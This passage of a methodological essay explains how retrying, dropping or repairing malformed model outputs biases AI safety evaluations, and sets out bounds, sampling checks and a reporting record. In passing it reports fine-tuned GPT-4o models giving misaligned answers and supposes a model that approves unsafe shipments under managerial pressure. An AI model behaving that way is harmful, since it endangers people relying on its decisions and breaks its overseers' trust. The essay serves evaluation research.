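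The exact cutoff can matter for the same reason. Nadaf's rule accepts answers with a coherence score of exactly 50, while Dubiński and colleagues exclude them. Their judge's instructions use 50 as the example score for an answer that "kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused". A judge may well give that score often, so the difference between "above 50" and "at least 50" could affect many answers.

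Dubiński and colleagues use a much stricter cut-off for prompts that embed the question in a programming template. They exclude answers with a coherence score of 99 or less, so in practice only a perfect score passes. One set of fine-tuned GPT-4o models had a misalignment rate of 0.4% with this template and 0.3% with a prompt about preparing a class. The rates are similar, but the filters were very different. An answer with a coherence score of 90 would count toward the second rate but not the first.

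None of this could account for the study's largest effects. With a training mix that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time when the prompt asked for a Python string and less than 0.4% of the time in the standard condition, without that request. Even if the filters had removed nine-tenths of the answers to the Python prompt, misaligned answers would still make up 2.5% of all the answers generated for that prompt. The filters could still hide some harmful code in the standard condition.

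The same study also reports a much lower rate, which missing answers could distort more easily. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times as often as without it. Three models answered eight questions 100 times each, so the analysis included at most 2,400 answers per condition. That makes 0.41% about ten misaligned answers, compared with roughly one without the prompt. If the judge had refused to grade ten other misaligned answers, or the coherence filter had removed them, the true rate could be twice as high.

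## How can the bias be measured or bounded?

Evaluators can often measure or bound the bias from repairs with records they already have. Some methods need only counts of readable and malformed first attempts, but the most informative ones need the text of the malformed outputs. A pipeline that overwrites each failed attempt with its retry destroys that text. If it also doesn't count the failed attempts, nobody can recover the validity rate, and none of these methods will work on the finished results.

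### Comparing validity rates

The first step is to calculate the validity rate separately for each model, condition and type of prompt. Sometimes no further step is needed. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify how widely a cultural norm applies, 17 of 21 models produced no unparseable responses on any task, so the treatment of such responses can't have affected those models' scores.

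A chi-squared test shows whether chance could explain a difference in the rate of unreadable replies between conditions. It compares the number of unreadable replies in each condition with the number expected if all conditions had the same rate. Temkit's study of yes-or-no judgements gave a value of 96.58, well above the threshold of about 7.8 for significance at the 5% level. But with 84,088 responses even a trivial difference can be significant, so the size of the gap, at most 3.4 points, matters more than the test result.

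Equal validity rates across conditions are reassuring because many causes of bias would make them unequal, but the content of the malformed replies may still differ between conditions. Suppose 80% of replies are readable in each of two conditions and 10% of the readable ones show misbehaviour. If the malformed replies misbehave 5% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other, the true rates are 9% and 18%, but the reported rate is 10% in both.

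Equal rates can also hide an exchange, in which a treatment makes the replies to some prompts readable and the replies to others unreadable. For randomised experiments, the economics paper *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) suggests comparing the background characteristics of the cases that remain in each group as a partial check. An evaluator can likewise compare the mix of prompts that received readable replies in each condition. If far fewer of one condition's readable replies are to questions about violence, for example, the two sets aren't comparable. The check misses any exchange between prompts with similar recorded characteristics.

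### Worst-case bounds

*Worst-case bounds* are the lowest and highest values a rate could take if every missing case went one way or the other. With a validity rate *v* and a misbehaviour rate *a* among readable responses, they are

*va* and *va* + (1 − *v*).

In the earlier example of ordinary requests and dilemmas, 998 of 10,000 responses were readable and showed misbehaviour, and 2,100 were malformed. The true rate of 11.0% therefore lies between bounds of 10.0% and 31.0%. The distance between the bounds is always 1 − *v*, however many responses there are. Sampling error widens the range to about 9.4% to 31.9%.

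According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys in the 1950s and gave them up because they were often very wide. The economist Charles Manski later revived them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defends them as a starting point because they assume nothing about why data are missing. Assuming that data are missing at random gives a single number instead of a range, but may make the result much less credible.

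Counting every invalid output as wrong gives a lower bound on accuracy, and counting every one as correct gives an upper bound. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested how well models predict individual people's survey answers. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for a probability distribution over the answers to US survey questions, 57% of its outputs were invalid. They report an accuracy of 0.51 with those outputs dropped and 0.22 with them counted as wrong, and call these figures "both bounds". The lower bound is 0.22, but the upper bound is 0.22 + 0.57 = 0.79, not 0.51, and 0.79 is above the 0.59 that a simple demographic lookup table scored. Their conclusion that the model doesn't beat the table still holds for a user who needs a usable answer every time, because every invalid output is a failure for that user.

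Zhang and Martinez ran a similar check on their judge models, 5.8% of whose ratings could not be parsed. The total error rate changed by at most 0.061 whether they counted those ratings as all positive, counted them as all negative or dropped them. But that total combines false acceptances and false rejections, and counting every missing rating as positive raises false acceptances and lowers false rejections, so the changes can offset each other. Counting every missing rating as a mistake would give the worst case, in which the change could be considerably larger. Weng and colleagues also reported too narrow a range for the safety judge whose outputs were least readable, because they omitted the cases they had set aside.

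When an evaluator compares two conditions, the bound on the difference is as wide as the two conditions' bounds combined. Temkit filled in the unreadable verdicts twice, first to shrink the measured effect of conversation history as much as possible and then to enlarge it as much as possible. The effect was −0.17 standard deviations with the unreadable verdicts dropped, −0.025 with the first set of filled-in verdicts, and −0.32 with the second.

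Temkit concludes that the effect keeps the same direction across the range, which is true of the estimates but doubtful once sampling error is included. The *t*-statistic of −2.33 at the weaker extreme treats 8,387 measurements as independent, but Temkit estimates elsewhere that they carry about as much information as 870. With 870 measurements, the *t*-statistic would be roughly −0.75, and the effect would be indistinguishable from zero. Temkit also notes that the observed difference of −0.17 lies near the middle of the range, and presents this as somewhat reassuring. However, this is mostly a result of the arithmetic, because the midpoint always falls near the observed difference when both conditions lose a similar, small share of replies.

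The rule in *Hearsay or Fact?* accounts for sampling error. It gives each missing unit the value least favourable to the conclusion, recalculates the confidence interval, and treats the conclusion as robust to the missing data only if the new interval still supports it.

### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

Extra assumptions narrow the bounds. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one narrows them, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they believe. For the running example, the steps could look like this.

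| Assumption about the malformed replies | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% to 31.0% |
| They misbehave at most as often as readable replies to the same type of prompt | 10.0% to 16.0% |
| They misbehave exactly as often as those readable replies | 16.0% |

The middle assumption is plausible if most malformed replies are refusals. In the version of the example where most are justifications for doing the wrong thing, the true rate is 22.0%, which only the first row contains.

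The last row shows the result of *reweighting*, the correction for data missing at random. Each readable response gets a weight of 1/*v*, using the *v* for its type of prompt. For dilemmas, *v* is 0.60, so the 900 readable misbehaving responses count as 1,500. Reweighting gives the same result as retrying until every reply is valid, but it needs no new calls to the model. Here the result is five points too high for the same reason.

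Reweighting can't help with a prompt that has no readable responses if no similar prompt has any either. When the validity rate *v* is very low, a few responses can dominate the result. If *v* is 2%, for example, each readable response counts 50 times.

An assumption about some of the missing results is easier to defend than one about all of them. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studied HIV prevalence in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection and others because people had moved house. It treated both kinds of missing result as unrelated to HIV status and kept worst-case bounds for the rest. If a disk fault had garbled 600 of the 2,100 malformed outputs at random, the evaluator could leave those 600 out, and the bounds would become 998 and 2,498 out of 9,400, or 10.6% and 26.6%.

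The evaluator needs a record of why each output was lost. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which tests how models combine pieces of evidence, keeps such a record. It resends a request only after a network or server error, and at most once. Refusals, truncated replies and other unreadable answers stay in every estimate with a flag, scored as if the model had left the starting probability unchanged. That score is a guess, but it has little effect on the estimates for a model such as Luna, which had 11 final failures, nine of them refusals, in what must have been about 14,400 requests.

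### Tipping points

A *tipping-point analysis* calculates how the missing cases would have to behave to overturn a conclusion. Suppose a developer claims that the model in the running example misbehaves less than 15% of the time. If *b* is the misbehaviour rate among malformed outputs, the overall rate is 10.0% + 0.21*b*, which reaches 15% when *b* is about 24%. The misbehaviour rate among readable replies to the dilemmas is 30%, so the claim needs some evidence about the malformed ones.

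The same calculation works for comparisons. Suppose 95% of model A's outputs are valid and 20% of those show misbehaviour, while 80% of model B's are valid and 12% of those do. Valid misbehaving answers then make up 19.0% of all A's outputs and 9.6% of all B's. B is really the worse model if

9.6% + 0.20*b*<sub>B</sub> > 19.0% + 0.05*b*<sub>A</sub>.

*b*<sub>B</sub> has to exceed 47% if none of A's malformed outputs show misbehaviour, and 72% if all of them do. Misbehaviour would therefore have to be at least four times as common in B's malformed outputs as in its valid ones, which is unlikely if most of the malformed outputs are refusals but possible if most are arguments for the harmful option. Reading a few dozen of them would usually settle the question. If 5 of 50 randomly chosen outputs showed misbehaviour, the 95% confidence interval for *b*<sub>B</sub> would extend to only about 22%.

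### Trimming bounds

The tipping-point calculation concerns everything the two models wrote. Sometimes the question is only how they compare on the prompts where both keep to the format. Lee developed *trimming bounds* for a similar problem, in studying whether the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raises wages. Researchers can observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme also affects who has a job.

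For models A and B, the method assumes that whatever is valid for B would also be valid for A. Of every 100 prompts, A then gives valid answers to the 80 that B does and to 15 more. Those 15 are 15.8% of A's 95 valid answers. Nobody knows from the totals which ones they are, so the method removes them in the two most extreme ways:

- If all 15 are among A's 19 misbehaving answers, 4 of the remaining 80 misbehave, or 5.0%.
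- If none of the 15 misbehave, 19 of the remaining 80 do, or 23.8%.

B's rate on those 80 prompts is 12%, so A could be anywhere from 7 points better to nearly 12 points worse. The bounds therefore don't show whether A or B is better, although the published rates of 20% and 12% appear to rank them clearly.

The amount trimmed depends on the gap between the validity rates, not on how many answers are missing, so the bounds can be very narrow even when many are missing. About 54% of wages were missing 90 weeks into Lee's study, yet the trimming bounds on the programme's wage effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, limits that also allowed for sampling error ran from −3.7% to 11.2%, while worst-case bounds ran from −75% to 80%. Similarly, if A were valid 81% of the time instead of 95%, its bounds would be 19.0% and 20.3%, both well above B's 12%.

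Most of the precision of these bounds comes from assuming that A gives a valid answer whenever B does. Lee calls this kind of assumption "fundamentally untestable" with data from such an experiment, because each person is either offered the programme or not. It is often doubtful for language models, since A may refuse some questions that B answers. Without it, up to 20 of A's 95 valid answers and 5 of B's 80 could be to prompts that the other model failed, and the difference between A and B could be anywhere from −12.8 to +19.2 points. These wider bounds still require the two validity rates to add up to more than 100%.

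Trimming separately within groups, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) describes, can tighten the bounds. Suppose half the prompts are ordinary requests that both models always answer validly, and all of B's extra failures are on dilemmas. If A misbehaves in 20% of its valid answers to each type, the 15 trimmed answers must all come from dilemmas, where only 9 of A's answers misbehave. A's lower bound therefore rises from 5.0% to 12.5%, just above B's 12%. Grouping also allows the assumption to hold in opposite directions for different types of prompt, though *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) cautions that it may be too strong even within a group.

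Unlike Lee, evaluators can give the same prompt to both models. With results for each prompt, they can compare A and B directly on the prompts where both answers were valid, without trimming. They can also check whether B is ever more reliable than A on a particular prompt. Trimming is most useful when readers have only the published totals or when each prompt appears in a single condition. Neither method shows what the malformed outputs contained.

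### Reading a sample of the malformed outputs

To find out what malformed outputs contained, evaluators can first run a more tolerant parser on the stored text, which takes very little computation. *ScopeBench* did this with patterns that allowed for bold labels, visible reasoning and one-word answers. It then resent the prompts whose outputs were still unreadable, once each, for three models, and none of the new replies could be parsed. Such a result suggests that the failures are a stable reaction to certain prompts rather than random errors, since a second attempt would have fixed many random errors.

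A new parser can also expose errors among replies that seemed readable. Temkit's first parser checked for "no" before "yes" and used broader patterns for "no". A balanced version moved 325 replies from unreadable to "yes" and 1,643 from "no" to "yes", and the measured effect grew from −0.14 to −0.17. A hand check should include some replies that seemed readable.

The next step is to draw a random sample of the malformed outputs and have people label them. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are readable and show misbehaviour and 210 are malformed. A reader labels 100 of the malformed ones and finds misbehaviour in 5. The estimated rate is

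10.0% + 0.21 × 5% ≈ 11.0%.

The standard error of the 5% is about 2.2 points. Multiplied by 0.21, it adds about half a point of uncertainty to the final rate, less than the one point from having only 1,000 outputs. In an afternoon, the reader has replaced bounds 21 points apart with an estimate nearly as precise as if every output had been readable. If the reader had found no misbehaviour, *b* could still be as high as about 3%, which would add at most 0.6 points to the final rate.

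A sample used to measure the bias has to come from the malformed outputs. Srivastava and colleagues checked their parser on a random sample of 500 responses of all kinds and found that it failed on 1.3%. They attribute 47% of the failures to contradictory answers, 31% to extreme length and 22% to endless repetition. If those failures all came from the 500, the percentages are based on only six or seven responses.

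The half-point figure also assumes that the 100 outputs are independent. If many are repeated attempts at the same few prompts, the true standard error is larger. For Zhang and Martinez's repeated ratings, it was typically about 2.7 times larger, which would turn half a point into more than one point here. Sampling across many prompts reduces the problem.

Some outputs have no content because they are blank, stop after three words or repeat a number until they reach the length limit. It is better to give these outputs their own label and apply worst-case bounds to them alone than to guess what the model would have said, which only replaces one invented answer with another. If 5 of the 100 sampled outputs show misbehavior, 75 don't and 20 have no content, the rate lies between 10.0% + 0.21 × 5% and 10.0% + 0.21 × 25%, or roughly 11% to 15%.

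In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) combined double sampling with worst-case bounds for experiments on people. Double sampling, the older of the two methods, makes an extra effort to reach a random sample of the people who didn't respond. In their survey experiment on political polarisation, 536 of 1,980 participants didn't complete the second questionnaire. The researchers offered 100 of them four dollars instead of one, and 72 answered. The width of the worst-case bounds on the effect fell from 3.25 points to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 6, but the bounds still included zero.

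Double sampling assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given the first time, which Coppock and colleagues call *outcome stability*. A larger payment or a different interviewer could change their answer. Reading a model's stored output avoids this risk because the reader sees the original response. Resending the prompt or rerunning a truncated reply with a higher token limit doesn't avoid it, though the higher limit can show what the model does when it has room to finish.

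### A randomised test of retrying

Evaluators who want to keep their retry loop can test whether it distorts the result. They randomly split the malformed outputs into two groups, retry the prompts in one group until the answers are readable, and have people grade the original text in the other. If retrying does not distort the result, the two groups should show about the same rate of misbehaviour. The difference between the two rates, multiplied by the malformed share of all outputs (1 − *v*), estimates the bias.

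In the running example, the 210 malformed outputs are split into two groups of 105. Retrying one group should produce about 30 misbehaving answers (28.6%), and grading the other should find about 5 (4.8%). Multiplying the 23.8-point difference by 0.21, the share of outputs that are malformed, gives an estimated bias of 5.0 points. This matches the gap between the 16.0% measured with retrying and the true 11.0%. The estimate's standard error is about one point, so 210 failures are enough to detect a bias of this size but not one of half a point.

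The same people should grade both groups without knowing which is which. Otherwise a difference between human graders and the parser could look like an effect of retrying. If the budget allows, grading every original and retrying every prompt is even better, because each failed original can then be compared with its own retry. Published evaluations don't seem to have used this design, although it needs little beyond the stored first attempts.

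A third group could receive the pipeline's usual error message instead of a plain retry, which would separate the effect of the message from the effect of asking again.

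## What should a study report about repairs?

The methods for measuring or bounding the bias need numbers that only the people who ran the evaluation have, such as how many first attempts the parser could read. Readers can use these methods only if the study publishes those numbers, but many papers leave out even more basic details.

### What papers and templates record now

*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) audited 55 papers that evaluated language models in multi-stage systems, such as agents with tools. Of these papers, 75% lacked randomness controls (random seeds, the number of runs or the sampling strategy), and 61% lacked intermediate traces, such as logs of tool calls. The traces matter more for repairs because a reader would expect to find a failed attempt and its retry in them.

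Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct 20 of these evaluations from each paper and its appendix alone, and they report success in two cases. That count may be too high, because success required full details of every essential component, and their own breakdown lists none of the 20 papers as fully specifying the model, the generation settings or the prompt. However, the test ignored linked code, which might have filled some of the gaps.

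The proposed reporting card has ten fields, none of them specifically for retries or invalid outputs. An author could describe repairs under "evaluation protocol", which covers metrics, aggregation and scoring, but the card doesn't require this. The audit didn't check whether papers mentioned repairs, so it can't show how common silent repair is.

An earlier card in *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) has fields for each benchmark's metric, score and prompting method, a section on safety evaluations, and free-text footnotes. It has no field for invalid outputs either. A completed card for the open model OLMo 2 lists a safety score of 80.6 with "N.A" as its metric. From that row, a reader can't tell whether an unreadable reply raised the score, lowered it or was excluded from it.

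*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared data format and public repository for evaluation results, comes closer. It defines one record for the whole run and an optional file with an entry for each test item. Each entry must include how the program extracted the answer, and it can also include an error. The format's documentation gives "refusals, timeouts, or API errors" as examples, so a refusal, which is something the model did, goes in the same field as a network fault. Neither the run record nor the per-item file has a dedicated field for the number of attempts or the validity rate, although results imported from Inspect can include the retry settings.

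Importing results can itself change how missing scores affect accuracy. When the repository's converter for lm-evaluation-harness finds no numerical score for an item, it enters a zero and marks the answer incorrect. Anyone who recalculates accuracy from those entries will count a missing score as a wrong answer.

Optional fields also tend to stay empty. The repository lists the platform that ran the model as unreported or unknown for almost 99% of runs. Most of its records come from papers and leaderboards, and Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records so they can include these results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) likewise proposes a "permissive reporting standard" instead of a checklist. Permissive reporting suits an archive of old results, but researchers publishing a new study have the missing numbers and can be asked for them.

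The US standards agency NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, and the agency asked for comments on any important practices the draft had missed.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, completed its own guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It tells evaluators who revise a prompt between runs, for example to reduce refusals, to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The same documentation would make re-prompting visible. But the guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do, and it excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in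 a certain way. Reducing refusals can help to reveal a capability, but in a propensity evaluation it can change the behaviour being tested.

### How Inspect separates failures

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect has more detailed rules. A scorer can return a verdict, raise an error if scoring broke down, or mark the result as unscored if it could not reach a verdict. Only verdicts enter the metrics.

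| Item | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model answered correctly | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | The model answered incorrectly | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Scoring raised an error | None | No |
| 4 | The judge's verdict was unreadable | Unscored | No |

The reported accuracy is 1/2, although the model attempted all four items. It would be 1/4 if both missing results were wrong answers and 3/4 if both were right. Inspect's summary lists two scored items and one unscored item, and it records the error separately with item 3. If a paper copied only those two counts, the study would appear to have tested three items.

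The result also depends on the run settings. By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error, so the example assumes that the evaluator has changed this setting. Inspect can also be set to score whatever the model had done before an error. With that option, if item 3 had failed while the model was still working and its partial answer was wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3.

The policy also explains why Inspect counts the tested model's malformed outputs as wrong but leaves out items for which the judge's verdict is unreadable. The judge is part of the measuring instrument, so its failure is not evidence about the tested model's answer.

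Inspect has reason labels for an invalid format, an empty reply, a refusal by the tested model, and a failure of the judge or scoring program. With these labels, an evaluator can recalculate a misbehaviour rate without treating every malformed output as harmless. But the labels' accuracy depends on the scorer that assigns them. A scorer that searches the output for an A or B and finds neither will label it as an invalid format, even if the model clearly refused.

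Averaging can hide missing verdicts. Inspect can run each item several times (in *epochs*), and by default it averages the results before counting the scored items. If an item has one correct answer and one unreadable verdict, its average is 1, and the summary shows one scored item and no unscored ones. Similarly, nine unreadable verdicts out of ten could disappear from the summary. The log keeps the result of each epoch, so evaluators who want the true number of missing verdicts should count them there.

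Retrying after a scoring error can also replace the response under evaluation. If a request to the judge ends in an API error, `retry_on_error` can rerun the whole item, including the tested model's answer. If a provider's filter blocked the grading request for a harmful response and the provider reported the block as an API error, the retry could replace that response with a milder one.

### Reporting validity apart from content

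Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors publish the denominator rule, the rate of invalid responses, the exact prompt, the generation settings, and the program or judge that reads the answers. In their audit, one score fell from 100.0% to 0.2% when the denominator changed. If benchmark authors also store the raw outputs, other researchers can re-score them. Authors also have to state any decisions that can't be worked out from the released files, such as whether a partly correct answer should earn credit.

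Two benchmarks from 2026 show how useful such figures are. *LeanReviewBench* publishes the number of valid outputs next to each model's scores. The small model Gemma 4 E4B had to judge whether each of 197 formal mathematical statements matched its informal version, once with a short prompt and once with a prompt that asked for a structured analysis. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

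| Prompt | Valid outputs | F1 on valid outputs | Accuracy on all 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 188 | 0.326 | 49.2% |
| Structured | 42 | 0.667 | 13.7% |

The structured prompt doubled the F1 score but cut accuracy by almost three-quarters. Readers who saw only the F1 scores would probably conclude that the model had become much better at the task. The count of 42 shows that the higher score covers only about a fifth of the inputs.

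In the other benchmark, models read mystery stories and picked out the important clues and the people involved in the crime. Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, report that 47 of 70 runs fully followed the output format, but that they could score the content of 67. They did not repair the raw responses. If the JSON was broken but the selections were legible, they scored the selections and recorded the format failure separately. They also explain why they excluded the other three runs. Two cited sentence numbers that didn't exist in the story, and one had unreadable entries in its selections.

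Readers can calculate bounds from that information. In the second story, 31 of 37 scorable runs (83.8%) accused the same three innocent characters. All three excluded runs came from this story, so the share among all 40 runs lies between 77.5% and 85%. Models tended to make the same mistake regardless of how the excluded runs are counted.

### The comparison with clinical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a trial. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting randomised trials include a flow diagram that shows how many people the researchers randomised, treated, lost and analysed in each group, with the reasons for the losses. *Intention-to-treat analysis* keeps all participants in their assigned groups, even if they stopped taking the drug. Excluding those who stopped could make a drug look better than it is, because the drug may have harmed them. Dropping malformed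 outputs can distort a comparison between two prompts in the same way.

Evaluators can use the flow diagram almost unchanged, but they have to count attempts as well as prompts. Retrying a prompt after a malformed output is like replacing a patient who left a trial with a similar patient who stayed. The final number of participants would look complete, and readers could detect the replacement only from a count of everyone who had ever enrolled.

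Intention-to-treat analysis is harder to apply to evaluations. Its main purpose is to preserve random assignment, which an evaluation that reports a single rate or compares two models doesn't have. It also doesn't specify how to handle missing outcomes. Trial researchers who lose contact with a patient have to assume an outcome, whereas evaluators can usually read what the model wrote.

Patients outside trials stop taking their drugs too, so including those who stopped gives a realistic estimate of what prescribing the drug achieves. But a format failure may occur only in the evaluation. The comparison with drug trials therefore supports keeping every prompt in the denominator, but not scoring every malformed output as a failure.

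### A minimal record

A study could make its repairs visible with seven entries:

1. **Prompts planned**, for each model and condition.
2. **First-attempt validity**, also for each model and condition. Infrastructure failures belong in a separate count.
3. **Reasons for failure**, with refusals separate from formatting errors, truncated replies and blanks.
4. **The repair rule**, which the researchers fix before they see any results. It includes the wording of any error message and the limit on attempts.
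5. **Attempts used**, and the number of prompts that never produced a readable answer.
6. **The score under at least two rules**. One is the rule the study used, and the other keeps every planned prompt in the denominator.
7. **Raw outputs**, including failed attempts, in a file that later repairs don't overwrite.

The fourth entry is there because researchers who choose a rule after seeing the responses can choose their result. In the earlier example of ordinary requests and dilemmas, the same responses gave scores from 10.0% to 31.0%, depending on the rule. The rule can be as simple as never resampling a malformed reply, which is what Santos and colleagues decided.

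A hypothetical study shows what a record of repairs adds. A model plays a safety clerk who has to approve or hold a shipment that failed an inspection. To test whether pressure leads to more unsafe approvals, researchers write 2,000 scenarios and randomly assign half to a neutral prompt and half to a prompt in which a manager demands results. When a reply is malformed, their program resends the same prompt up to twice, then drops the reply if it is still malformed. Afterwards, people read all 340 malformed first attempts.

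| Entry | Neutral | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts planned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests resent after network faults | 4 | 7 |
| Readable first attempts | 900 | 760 |
| Malformed: declined to decide | 60 | 195 |
| Malformed: approved in the wrong format | 6 | 10 |
| Malformed: held in the wrong format | 14 | 5 |
| Malformed: cut off or blank | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts used, without network faults | 1,160 | 1,390 |
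| Dropped after three attempts | 45 | 110 |
| Approvals after repairs | 101 of 955 (10.6%) | 153 of 890 (17.2%) |
| Approvals in first attempts | 9.6% to 11.6% | 12.4% to 15.4% |
| Raw outputs saved | 1,160 | 1,390 |

The last pair of rates counts every planned prompt. The approvals include those that people found in malformed outputs as well as those in readable ones (90 and 114). Each rate is a range because nobody knows whether the cut-off and blank replies would have ended in approval. With the neutral prompt, for example, there were 96 clear approvals, and there would be 116 if all 20 of those replies had ended in approval.

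A paper that gave only the repaired scores would report that pressure raised unsafe approvals by 6.6 percentage points. In the first attempts, the increase is between 0.8 and 5.8 points, before allowing for sampling error of nearly three points either way. Pressure may still make the model less safe, but the evidence for that is much weaker than it appears from the repaired scores alone.

The record also shows where the difference comes from. Under pressure, the model declined to decide 195 times, more than three times as often as with the neutral prompt. The program's retries added 39 approvals to the pressure score, although people had found only 10 approvals in the original malformed replies. The rise in refusals may be the study's most interesting result, but the repaired scores don't show it.

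### Objections to the record

Most of this record adds little work for researchers who object that they already have too many forms to fill in, because an evaluation program can count attempts and failures as it runs. That meets the standard proposed by Dhar and colleagues, who argue that evaluation reports should be "easy to write" and shouldn't require much extra computation. In the invented study, the main text would need only a sentence or two, such as "The parser could read 900 of 1,000 first attempts with the neutral prompt and 760 of 1,000 under pressure. Approval rates were 10.6% and 17.2% after up to two retries, and 9.6–11.6% and 12.4–15.4% in first attempts." The rest could go in an appendix.

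Reading the malformed outputs takes more work. A study with thousands of them can label a random sample. A study with a validity rate of 99.9% can skip this step, since the malformed outputs could change its score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Researchers who read none of them can still publish worst-case bounds as the second score. In the invented study, these would be 9.0% to 19.0% for the neutral prompt and 11.4% to 35.4% under pressure.

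Some outputs are too sensitive to publish because they may contain instructions for an attack or reveal test questions that future models could learn from. A study can still keep the raw outputs without releasing them. Berriche and colleagues share their total scores and settings through *Every Eval Ever* but withhold the content of individual questions. Studies could report repairs in the same way, because the number of refusals in each condition reveals almost nothing about what the model wrote.

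Readers would then have to trust the counts. *Every Eval Ever*'s format partly addresses this by letting the record for a run include the number of rows in the output file and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. If researchers published both with their results, an auditor who was later given the file could confirm that it was the original. The file could still have been incomplete when the researchers computed the checksum.

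The last objection is that counting malformed outputs penalises models for their formatting when the study is about something else. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks treated following the format as part of the skill under test. In their own standardised runs, they therefore used a judge to assess each answer's meaning and didn't mark answers wrong for superficial formatting differences.

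The objection is a good reason not to count every malformed output as wrong in the main score, but not a reason to leave those outputs out of the report. A separate validity rate doesn't lower any model's score, and it lets readers distinguish a model that answered badly from one whose answers the program couldn't read. In a test of misbehaviour, where zero means no misbehaviour, giving malformed outputs the usual zero would score a model that approved the unsafe shipment in the wrong format the same as one that held it.
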